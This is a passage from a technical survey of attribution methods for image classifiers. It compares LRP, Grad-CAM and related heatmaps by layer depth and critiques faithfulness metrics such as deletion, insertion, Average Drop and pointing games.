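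*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to tune the rule parameters for each layer of VGG-16. Average sensitivity was 1.16 for LRP-0, 0.42 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for the tuned alpha-beta rule. Grad-CAM's low value fits the idea that a short backward pass is more stable, although a coarse, upsampled map would probably vary less anyway. The tuned rule also had a much higher faithfulness score than LRP-0, but its reported score of 1.46 is hard to interpret because the paper defines the score as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1.

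Low sensitivity alone is not enough to recommend a rule. A map that mostly reproduces the edges in the photograph is very stable, and the z-plus rule can produce such maps because the upper layers hardly affect them. Explaining a second class on the same image and seeing whether the map changes is a useful check.

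## What is lost in the layers that are skipped

A map can be exactly right at the layer where it stops and still not show which parts of the photograph the network used. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, define an explanation at a hidden layer as a function of that layer's activations and of the weights and outputs of the layers above, so the weights below don't enter the calculation. If two photographs produce the same activations at that layer, they get the same map, even if the evidence is in different pixels. The same is true of two networks with identical upper layers whose lower layers compute the same activations from different parts of the image.

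### Cell size and receptive field

Each cell of a 7×7 map covers a patch of 32×32 pixels in the heatmap. The patch is as wide as the total stride (the distance between the centres of neighbouring cells), but the cell's receptive field is much wider. The table gives both widths for several stopping layers in VGG-16, calculated with the formula from Araujo and colleagues.

| Stopping layer in VGG-16 | Grid | Patch per cell | Receptive field |
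|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 1 | 224×224 | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |
| End of block 2 | 112×112 | 2 pixels | 14 pixels |
| End of block 3 | 56×56 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels |
| End of block 4 | 28×28 | 8 pixels | 92 pixels |
| End of block 5 | 14×14 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels |
| After the last pooling | 7×7 | 32 pixels | 212 pixels |

Stopping just before the last pooling layer, as Grad-CAM usually does on VGG-16, cuts the patch each map cell covers to a quarter of its area, but the receptive field only shrinks from 212 to 196 pixels wide. The 14×14 map therefore looks much finer than the 7×7 map, even though each of its cells depends on nearly as much of the image.

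The effective receptive field, or how strongly each of those pixels influences the cell, is harder to determine because it depends on the trained weights. As a rough guide, if all the kernel weights were equal and the pooling layers took averages, only about a fifth of the influence on a cell of the 7×7 grid would come from the cell's own patch, and about 6% for a cell of the 14×14 grid. Trained kernels have unequal weights and max pooling keeps only the largest value, so the real shares could be higher or lower, and they vary from image to image. In ResNet-50, the theoretical receptive fields are so wide that the whole image can influence most cells of the last grid.

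This also means that erasing the background cells of the last grid would not keep background information from reaching the classifier, because the remaining cells can still carry it.

Bilinear upsampling can't undo any of this, because it interpolates between the cells' scores without using the photograph or the network. If two neighbouring cells have scores of 0 and 8, the heatmap rises by 0.25 per pixel between their centres. This ramp would be the same if a single pixel had provided all the evidence, even though it looks like a gradual increase in importance.

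The brightest point of such a heatmap is always the centre of a cell, although a border cell stays equally bright from its centre to the edge of the image. The corner of a 32×32-pixel cell is about 23 pixels from its centre. The pointing game allows an error of 15 pixels, so a map can peak in the right cell and still miss a small object in that cell's corner.

### Which pixels in the cell

If a cell has four pixels below it with values (0, 3, 0, 1) and connecting weights (1, 1, 0, 0), its activation is 3. If the map is exact at this layer and gives the cell a relevance of 3, one more step of LRP-0 returns (0, 3, 0, 0). This is correct, since the activation drops to 0 without the second pixel and doesn't change without the fourth. Flat redistribution ignores the weights and returns 0.75 for every pixel.

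If the first two pixels swap values, the image becomes (3, 0, 0, 1) and the activation is still 3. LRP-0 moves all the relevance to the first pixel, while the flat result stays at 0.75 for each pixel. No method that stops at the cell can distinguish these two images, however it distributes the relevance afterwards.

Stopping early can also hide evidence against the class. With pixel values of (5, 2, 0, 0) and weights of (1, −1, 0, 0), the activation is again 3. LRP-0 returns (5, −2, 0, 0), showing that the second pixel lowered the activation. Flat redistribution assigns positive 0.75 to every pixel, including the second.

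For a large object this may not matter much, because a person can guess the contents of the highlighted patch. This is harder when the patch contains several plausible cues. In their comparison of coarse and fine heatmaps, Bach and colleagues observed that both classifiers seemed to rely more on hard edges than on texture, for example the edges of cutlery for the class "dining table". A 32-pixel cell over a laid table contains cutlery, plates and tablecloth, and a map that stops at that resolution gives all of them one score.

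### The right cell over the wrong patch

A lower layer can also move a signal sideways. For example, if a row of four patches has values (0, 6, 0, 0) and a convolution fills each cell with the value of its right-hand neighbour, the hidden layer is (6, 0, 0, 0). If the class score is the sum of the hidden cells, activation times gradient gives (6, 0, 0, 0), which is exact because removing the first hidden cell lowers the score by 6. But after upsampling, the heatmap highlights the first patch, which is empty. Continuing LRP-0 through the convolution would give (0, 6, 0, 0).

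A 3×3 kernel with one off-centre weight can move a signal by one cell. In the last block of VGG-16, each cell of the 14×14 grid corresponds to 16 pixels, so the three convolutions together could move a signal by 48 pixels. Transformer layers are even less restricted, because they can mix information from all positions at once.

Misplacing a highlight is a worse error than losing detail, because a reader can see that a map is coarse and allow for it, but a misplaced highlight looks just like a correct one.

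### Does the feature alignment assumption hold?

Upsampling is only justified if lower layers rarely do this. As Bassi and colleagues put it, the feature alignment assumption requires each activation to be influenced mostly by the input at the same relative position, and to carry information mostly from that position. An activation can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might react strongly to small changes in the input at its own position, while the part of its value that helps identify the class comes from further away.

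The main evidence that features roughly keep their position is that upsampled maps usually highlight sensible regions. Selvaraju and colleagues found this for Grad-CAM, and the boxes that Zhou and colleagues drew from CAM maps would have been much worse if trained networks routinely moved features across the image. The bell-shaped influence that Luo and colleagues derived also supports this assumption.

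However, this evidence only supports alignment to within roughly the size of an object. Most ImageNet objects are large, so a shift of 20 or 30 pixels would often go unnoticed. The evidence is also about localisation, so a map could pass the test because it was misplaced, for example if the classifier used the water but the map landed on the boat.

There is also no obvious reason why training should enforce alignment. With global average pooling, shuffling the positions of the last grid leaves every class score unchanged, so the classification loss does not depend on where a feature ends up. The local connectivity of the convolutions keeps features near their source, but this constraint is loose after many layers.

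Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a VGG-16 variant whose classifier could use only the top five rows of a 14×14 grid, which lie over the top 80 rows of pixels. It was only slightly less accurate than without the restriction. The top third of the photographs seems unlikely to have been enough for that, so the upper cells had probably learned to carry information from further down, where most of the object usually is. This suggests that ordinary classification training can break the alignment between cells and the pixels beneath them. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because the restriction made moving information upwards useful, which it isn't in an ordinary network.

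For normally trained convolutional networks, the assumption therefore seems good enough for identifying which of several large, well-separated objects mattered. It is not reliable enough for identifying which part of an object mattered, or whether the evidence was just inside or just outside the object's outline.

### Networks that learn to fool the coarse map

The clearest failures come from networks trained to produce good-looking maps. One remedy for a classifier that relies on the background is to penalise attribution there during training, using masks of the object. The extended version of the Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN) does this by comparing the Grad-CAM map for the class in the picture with the mask. It also erases the highlighted area and penalises the network if it still recognises the class in the rest, which encourages the map to cover the whole object.

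Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, proposed the ISNet, which applies the penalty to LRP maps at the pixels. Its training loss is

$$L = (1 - P)\, L_{\text{class}} + P\, L_{\text{heatmap}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $P$ sets the balance. The heatmap loss takes absolute relevances, divides them by the average over the object and penalises what remains on the background. A further term keeps the total relevance on the object within a normal range, since the network could otherwise satisfy the loss by producing empty or exploding maps. The ISNet uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in all layers except the first, which has a rule adapted to the limited range of pixel values. Once training is over, it needs neither masks nor heatmaps and runs like any other classifier.

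To test both methods, Bassi and colleagues added a small circle, square or triangle that indicated the class to the background of every training image. They tested each network on images with the same shapes, without shapes, and with shapes that indicated the wrong class. The three datasets contained 501 photographs of three dog breeds, 13,932 chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, and 30,000 photographs of faces. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

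| Dataset | Method | Shapes as in training | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Standard training | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Dogs | GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Dogs | ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| X-rays | Standard training | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| X-rays | GAIN | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| X-rays | ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Faces | Standard training | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
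| Faces | GAIN | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.633 |
| Faces | ISNet | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

The ISNet's scores hardly change between the three tests, so the shapes had almost no effect on it. Its low score on the dogs, about 0.55, is close to the 0.556 of a standard classifier trained without any shapes. GAIN depended on the shapes in all three datasets, and on the dogs it was barely better than standard training. Yet GAIN's Grad-CAM maps showed no attention to the background, a mismatch that Bassi and colleagues call spurious mapping. They tried much larger weights for GAIN's additional losses, but this did not close the gap.

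A grid with two cells shows how a network can do this. Suppose the first patch shows a dog and contributes 2 to the score, and the second contains the telltale shape and contributes 6. The hidden cells are (2, 6), the score is 8, and the penalty falls on the second cell. The network could learn to ignore the shape, but its lower layers could instead move the shape's signal into the first cell, making the hidden cells (8, 0). The score is still 8, but the penalty is gone because all the attribution at the hidden layer is now on the dog's cell. Continuing LRP-0 to the pixels would still assign 2 to the dog and 6 to the shape, so the penalty would still apply.

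Replacing Grad-CAM with truncated relevance propagation would not help, because the weakness comes from the layer where the explanation stops. The X-ray and face classifiers were DenseNets with global average pooling, and at the last feature grid of such a network, LRP-0 gives the same map as Grad-CAM does before applying its ReLU.

GAIN has another loophole, which the experiment doesn't separate from this one. It supervises only the map of the class in the picture, and Grad-CAM discards negative values. A network could therefore use the shape to lower the scores of all the other classes, and this would not appear in the supervised map even if every feature stayed in place. Bassi and colleagues designed the ISNet with this danger in mind, so it computes a map for every class and penalises relevance of either sign. Some of GAIN's dependence on the shapes may come from this loophole rather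 than from information that moved.

### How general is spurious mapping?

GAIN doesn't always fail. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* trained ResNet-50 classifiers on all 120 breeds of the Stanford Dogs dataset, with a number in the background that identified the breed. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of the classes, and 0.5 means guessing. GAIN's AUC barely changed, from 0.804 with the correct numbers to 0.803 with misleading ones, while the AUC for standard training fell from 1 to 0.454. The same paper reports spurious mapping for GAIN on X-rays, so whether it occurs seems hard to predict.

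Training on pixel-level maps has failed too. The COCO-on-Places dataset combines objects from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another, and in this version each class had its own kind of background. Bassi and colleagues report in their distillation study that a version of the ISNet classified only 15.2% of the images correctly when the backgrounds were new, compared with 27.2% for GAIN and 20.6% for standard training. The ISNet reached only 26% with familiar backgrounds, so it had hardly learned the task. Although a penalty on pixel-level maps is harder to evade, it seems to make training more difficult.

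Their own method avoids the conflict between the two losses. A teacher network receives the images with random noise in place of the background, and a student network receives the normal images and learns to reproduce the teacher's explanations. The student that learned from LRP maps at the pixels was 73.6% accurate with familiar backgrounds and 71.0% accurate with new ones. For the student that learned from Grad-CAM maps, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 29.6%.

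This fits spurious mapping well, because the Grad-CAM student depended on the backgrounds even though its teacher never saw them. But a student that learned from a map of squared activations at the same last layer fell only from 83.1% to 62.3%, so a coarse grid can't be the whole explanation. Squared activations may make spurious mapping harder, because a strong background signal shows up in them even when the class score doesn't depend on it.

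*Faster ISNet* describes LRP optimisation as immune to spurious mapping. That is plausible if it means only that moving a signal to a different position can't hide it, because the backward pass follows it back to its source. But LRP can still miss an input that affects the output. In the earlier example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, LRP-0 gives $x$ no relevance at $x = 2$, although removing $x$ would change the output. A background shape with the same saturated effect would incur no penalty. The ISNet's stable scores suggest that this didn't happen much in these experiments.

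The choice of rule also mattered. Bassi and colleagues had no success with the gamma or alpha-beta rules in preliminary tests. Gradient × Input at the pixels worked for the dogs with VGG-19, but with the much deeper DenseNet-121 the heatmap loss stayed high and unstable, probably because of gradient noise. To track the background down to the pixels, a method must keep a usable signal through all the layers.

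Maps at hidden layers can still help if the pixels are supervised too. *Faster ISNet* also applied the heatmap loss to LRP maps at several intermediate layers, which encourages each layer to keep background information out of the object's cells. On the 120 breeds, this raised the AUC on images without the numbers from 0.798 to 0.900 for one version and from 0.857 to 0.885 for another, so feature alignment can be trained, at least partly. A third version, which had already reached 0.905, did not improve.

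Spurious mapping is mainly a warning about what the architecture allows when nobody has optimised the classifier for its heatmaps. But if a network was trained or selected for its Grad-CAM maps, a clean map is almost no evidence that the network ignores the background. A better test is to change the background and check whether the output changes.

### Counting in bits

It would be useful to have a number for how much a map loses by stopping early. Information bottleneck attribution, which Schulz, Sixt and colleagues introduced in *Restricting the Flow* (2020), comes close to providing one. It replaces part of each activation $a$ at a hidden layer with noise:

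$$z = \lambda a + (1 - \lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over many images. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. For each image, the method searches for values of $\lambda$ that preserve the prediction while letting through as little information as possible. The information that passes through one activation is

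$$I = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[ -\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 \left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2 - 1}{2} \right] \text{ bits}$$

For an activation two standard deviations above its mean and $\lambda = 0.5$, this comes to about 1.2 bits. Summing over channels gives the bits for each cell, and the average of these figures over images is an upper bound on the information that gets through. A score near zero means that the network can reach the same prediction with noise in that cell, while scores from most attribution methods lack such a clear meaning.

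But these bits measure what the upper layers need from the grid, not which pixels the information came from. Drawing them over the photograph requires the same upsampling and assumption as any other coarse map. If a lower layer has moved the signal from the water to a cell over the boat, the map will show the bits on the boat.

Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues extended the method to input pixels in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). They first find the hidden features that the prediction depends on, then look for a bottleneck on the input that lets through only the pixels associated with those features. This brings the lower layers back into the calculation.

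The difference between the two maps doesn't measure the loss, because their figures are upper bounds under different noise. The formula also treats every value as independent, while neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other, so adding up the pixels counts much of the same information repeatedly. The bits are useful for comparing cells or pixels within one map, but there doesn't seem to be an accepted figure for how much is lost in the skipped layers.

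### What a hidden layer shows that the pixels don't

A backward pass that stops at a hidden layer also keeps something that a pixel map lacks, because it assigns relevance to each channel separately. At the 14×14 grid of VGG-16 there are 512 channels, which makes 100,352 relevances, twice as many as the image has pixels. Most of that detail disappears when the software adds up the channels to draw a heatmap. Adding up the positions instead gives one number per channel:

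$$R_k = \sum_u R_k(u)$$

If some channels in an intermediate layer respond mainly to fur and others to ears, the channels' relevance scores can show that the network recognised a cat more by its fur than by its ears. A pixel map can't separate fur from ears where they overlap.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this with full propagation. It pauses LRP at a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels, producing a heatmap for that channel alone. With the activations fixed, each LRP step is linear in the relevance it receives, so the heatmaps of all the channels add up to the ordinary LRP map.

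In the dense layer worked through earlier, for example, the second input had a total relevance of 3 under LRP-0, made up of 6 from neuron A and −3 from neuron B. The input was evidence for the class through neuron A and against it through neuron B, but the total makes it look only mildly helpful.

A channel's relevance score doesn't show what the channel responds to. To find out, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the channel received the most relevance, and a person then has to decide what they have in common. This works best when a channel responds to one recognisable thing, but a channel can also respond to several unrelated patterns, and a single concept can be spread over many channels.

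Computers can also compare internal heatmaps automatically. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) describes HUDD, a method that groups the images a network got wrong. HUDD computes LRP maps at every internal layer, keeps the channels separate, and measures the distance between two images by the difference between their maps. It then clusters the images at each layer and chooses the layer with the tightest clusters. For a network that detects where a driver is looking, one cluster might contain faces turned so far to the left that one eye is hidden. An engineer who recognises the pattern can collect more such images and retrain the network.

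HUDD never maps the relevance back to the image, so it needs no upsampling and no feature alignment assumption. But it compares relevance position by position, so the same cause in two different parts of the image could look like two causes.

Attaoui and colleagues also tested 99 ways of forming such clusters on six networks, using failures whose causes they knew. The best one clustered general image features from a network pre-trained on other pictures, without using relevance. With the best methods, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause on average, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. These methods also stayed reliable when a cause affected fewer than 10% of the failing images. Internal relevance may still work better when a general-purpose network extracts different features from failures that have the same cause inside the classifier, though the averages don't show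 whether it does.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used in their study of the horse pictures, groups attribution maps to find different decision strategies. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used its clusters to label which training images contained a misleading feature, so that other methods could correct the classifier. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the misleading pattern. Those few images matter most for correcting the classifier because they are the only training examples in which the shortcut fails.

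## How the methods compare at the same layer

In published comparisons, coarse maps usually score higher than pixel maps, even though they leave most of the network unexplained. This may be partly because explaining less of the network is easier, and partly because the measures favour coarse maps. Running every method at the same layer gives them all the same task. The measures need checking first, because most of them treat coarse and fine maps differently.

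### Deletion and insertion

Deletion replaces pixels with a reference value such as black, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracks how the class probability falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Let $x_{-q}$ be the image without its top fraction $q$ of pixels, and $x_{+q}$ the image with only that fraction left. Averaging the class probability $p_c$ over a set $Q$ of fractions gives the two scores:

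$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} p_c(x_{-q}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} p_c(x_{+q})$$

A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table gives some results from *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025), which used 3,000 ImageNet images per network.

| Method | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion |
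|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.154 |
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.257 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.075 | 0.339 | 0.117 | 0.395 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.453 | 0.139 | 0.563 |

Integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of the methods compared on ImageNet, probably because its top-ranked pixels are scattered. Removing them covers the image with speckle, which can ruin a prediction without specifically removing the evidence for it. Restoring them to a blank image also produces speckle, in which the network can't recognise much. With Grad-CAM, the tests remove and restore connected regions that contain whole features.

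The hidden activations support this explanation. During insertion on VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the activations at the last feature block and those of the original image was 0.26 with integrated gradients and 0.64 with Grad-CAM++. Deletion therefore tends to favour fine maps, while insertion tends to favour coarse ones, whether or not the maps are correct.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) reports the same artefact. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient produces a nearly constant, grid-like pattern with no useful information about where the object is. Deleting pixels in the order given by this pattern still made the network's confidence drop steeply.

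The size of the removed pieces also affects the comparison. If a test removes 16×16 patches, a pixel map must first be averaged over each patch. Averaging cancels some of the map's noise but also discards any correct detail within each patch. A coarse map loses almost nothing.

No replacement value is neutral. A black patch can look like an object, and a blurred patch still shows the colours of what was there. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which proposes a method that learns to rank image regions by importance, averages its results over black, mean and blurred references. Averaging makes the results depend less on any one reference, but the network is still classifying images unlike any it saw in training.

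### High insertion scores by another route

A map can also get a high insertion score for the wrong reason. Zhang and McMillan optimised maps directly for insertion, using a nested series of soft masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image. Their maps scored 0.729 on VGG-16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, far above Grad-CAM, but were fragmented and had the worst deletion scores in the ImageNet comparison.

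Two checks showed what had gone wrong. When the optimisation ran on an all-black image, which contains no evidence for anything, the convolutional networks still predicted the requested class for at least 92.8% of the targets. For the other check, Zhang and McMillan took each original image and removed channels from the last feature block, always choosing the one with the largest effect, until the class probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels and computed

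$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Ins}_{\text{without the channels}}}{\mathrm{Ins}}$$

The optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, with $\rho = 0.793$ on VGG-16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50. For Grad-CAM, $\rho$ was only 0.388 and 0.433, and for the other methods in the main comparison it was between 0.357 and 0.458. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels changed almost nothing. The partly restored images therefore produced the right output through features that had not supported the original prediction, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

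They also reduced it by blocking any optimisation step that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original image. In the strictest version, the insertion scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590, but $\rho$ dropped to 0.360 and 0.422, in line with ordinary methods.

This result is fairly favorable to Grad-CAM, whose insertion score does depend on the channels the network had used. It is also a reason for caution about methods tuned on the insertion score. The ratio is a rough measure, since setting channels to zero can create unnatural internal states, and no threshold marks when a map counts as rerouted.

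### Average Drop and its flaw

Average Drop needs only one altered image per map. It multiplies the photograph by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and compares the class score $o_c$ of this masked image with the original score $y_c$. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which masking raises the score. For $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, y_c^{(n)} - o_c^{(n)})}{y_c^{(n)}}, \qquad \mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[o_c^{(n)} > y_c^{(n)}\big]$$

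If masking lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed how easy it is to score well on both Average Drop and Average Increase. It tested Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, where it is 0. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (0.15% against 66.42%) and a higher Average Increase (45.51% against 5.92%). It had the best Average Drop on all six networks tested and the best Average Increase on four of them.

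Any measure that keeps only the highlighted area and masks the rest favours maps that highlight more. Coarse maps therefore have an advantage over compact ones, because their upsampled cells cover broad areas. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) measured an Average Drop (lower is better) of 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, and Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that they left out context the network needed. That may be right, since deletion and insertion also favoured Grad-CAM, but masking almost the whole picture would lower the score a lot even if the fingers were the only evidence.

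Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, to solve the problem. It is the harmonic mean of three terms:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed on the masked image. Complexity is in effect the map's average brightness, and it brings Fake-CAM's score down to 0.01 out of 100. But Complexity also penalises a map that correctly covers a large object, and Fake-CAM scores 100 for Coherency, so neither term measures whether the network based its decision on the highlighted pixels.

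*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the Fake-CAM objection and calls for better measures, but uses Average Increase anyway. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, says that researchers persistently disagree about evaluation and lists Average Drop among the widely used measures.

Scores from different papers are hardly comparable. For example, Poppi and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.196 for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet, while Zhang and McMillan measured 0.453.

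### Pointing games

The pointing game often counts any point inside the object's bounding box as a hit. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that the boxes in their 1,000 images covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random point would usually hit. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods they tested scored at least 0.92.

Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline, where a random map would score 0.18. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM fell from 0.98 to 0.58, level with VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. Gradient × Input scored 0.44. This stricter measure has the opposite bias, because a 32-pixel cell on an object's outline extends past the edge even if its score is right. They also took absolute values first, which counts evidence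 against the class as evidence for it.

Both versions assume that the evidence is on the object. The Fisher vector classifier in the boat comparison relied on the water, so a faithful map of that classifier would fail both.

The grid pointing game (GridPG) mostly avoids this assumption. It joins several photographs of different classes into a mosaic and explains one class at a time. If $P_i$ is the sum of all positive attributions in tile $i$, the score for that tile in an $n \times n$ mosaic is

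$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map of a 2×2 mosaic scores 0.25. Water now counts as correct evidence for "boat" if it is in the boat's tile. But if two tiles show different breeds of dog, the network may use features from both for either breed, in which case a faithful map will score below 1.

GridPG doesn't test detail, because a map only has to separate the four tiles of the mosaic. It also ignores negative attribution. Suppose a method gives one pixel in the wrong tile a score of 6 and its neighbour −6. The two cancel in a sum over the tile, but GridPG counts the 6 as an error, which lowers the scores of noisy pixel maps.

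### The same scans, different verdicts

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. The researchers trained a transformer on 3D breast MRI scans to distinguish no lesion, benign lesions and malignant lesions, then ran deletion and insertion on 116 test scans with several attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. They removed patches in four ways: replacing them with an extreme black value, an extreme white value or the lowest intensity in the scan, or using attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's computation. The table shows the deletion scores, where lower is better.

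| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM scores slightly worse than a random order when patches are blacked out, but much better than random when they are masked from attention. The black patches probably destroyed the prediction almost at once, since even the random order scored 0.355, close to the one third that a three-class classifier would average with no information. This left little room for a good map to score much better than random. Attention masking separates the methods better, but convolutional networks have no direct equivalent.

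The ranking also depended on how much of the deletion curve was measured. Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, over the whole curve. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, scoring 0.110 compared with 0.117 for Grad-CAM (lower is better).

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over all classes, for a fairer comparison with methods that can't target a class. Grad-CAM had clearly beaten HiResCAM in the class-specific test, but averaging reversed their order, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.475 and HiResCAM 0.421. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the exact ranking may not carry over to more accurate ones. The reversals are still a good reason to distrust a ranking based on a single protocol.

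### Every method at three depths

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) compared methods at the same layer, which most papers don't do. They ran every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and upsampled the hidden-layer maps bilinearly. The 2022 paper covered VGG11 and ResNet-18. Their extended version added LRP and five more networks, with VGG19 and ResNet-152 as the main examples.

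The test images were 2×2 mosaics of 448×448 pixels, built from photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each method produced 2,000 attributions per test. Because the network was so confident, each tile probably contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

On GridPG, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients localised poorly at the input pixels, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Both improved steadily at higher layers, and at the last layer they localised about as well as Grad-CAM. This undermines the common view that these methods are noisier than Grad-CAM, because that view usually rests on comparing their pixel maps with Grad-CAM's last-layer maps.

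For the ResNets, the three methods have the same formula at the last layer before Grad-CAM's ReLU, so their agreement there isn't really an empirical finding. VGG19 is more informative because it has three dense layers above the grid, but the mosaics may favor Grad-CAM there too. The dense layers slide over the larger grid in 64 overlapping positions, and the network averages the results. Each cell's gradient therefore combines many different position-specific weights and should vary less between positions than it would for a normal photograph.

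Grad-CAM and most related methods localised poorly except in layers near the output. At the input pixels, they highlighted edges in all four tiles regardless of the class and typically scored below a uniform map. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient at each position, behaved more like Gradient × Input.

The plain gradient scores 0.25 at the last layer. It leaves out the activations, so its map is uniform before the average pooling. Moving to the last layer is therefore not enough on its own.

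Rao and colleagues also tested two methods that perturb the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image, improved at higher layers. RISE, which averages many random masks weighted by the network's output, gave inconsistent results at all depths because every pixel visible in the same mask gets the same credit.

One version of LRP localised well at all depths and did best overall. It used the epsilon rule in the dense layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and a rule for pixel values in the first layer.

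### Tiles that can't affect the score

Since tiles can share evidence in GridPG, a low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. For a stricter test called DiFull, Rao and colleagues passed each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification head. The score for the top-left tile then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is an error. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right tiles to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

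Grad-CAM failed this test at its usual layer. It made the averaging error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in their network with a dead zone, but here the convolutional layers were ordinary pretrained ones. If both tiles of the class activate the same channels equally strongly, Grad-CAM gives them equal credit and the map scores 0.5.

Gradient × Input, integrated gradients, LayerCAM and LRP scored almost perfectly, with small losses from upsampling. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected tile can't change the network's score. However, LRP's z-plus rule can assign relevance to disconnected tiles if someone rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

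Passing DiFull doesn't prove much about a method. For gradient-based methods, it follows from the zero gradients in the disconnected tiles, and Gradient × Input passes at the pixels even though its maps there are too noisy to locate the correct tile on GridPG. The test also can't be used to check whether the attribution inside the correct tile is accurate. Failing is more informative, and the DiFull results are a clear reason to prefer activation times gradient to Grad-CAM at the same layer.

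Rao and colleagues also tested a more natural variant, DiPart, in which each tile keeps its own classification head but convolutions can reach into neighbouring tiles. The results were similar, except that the gradient-based methods scored gradually lower at layers closer to the input, as receptive fields crossed the tile borders.

### Why one version of LRP localises well everywhere

LRP's good results at the pixels could mean that it explains the lower layers better than gradients do. To test this, Rao and colleagues replaced the z-plus rule with the gamma rule and varied $\gamma$ from 0, which gives positive and negative contributions equal weight, to 0.25. Localisation was poor for values up to 0.01, especially at the pixels, and good for larger values.

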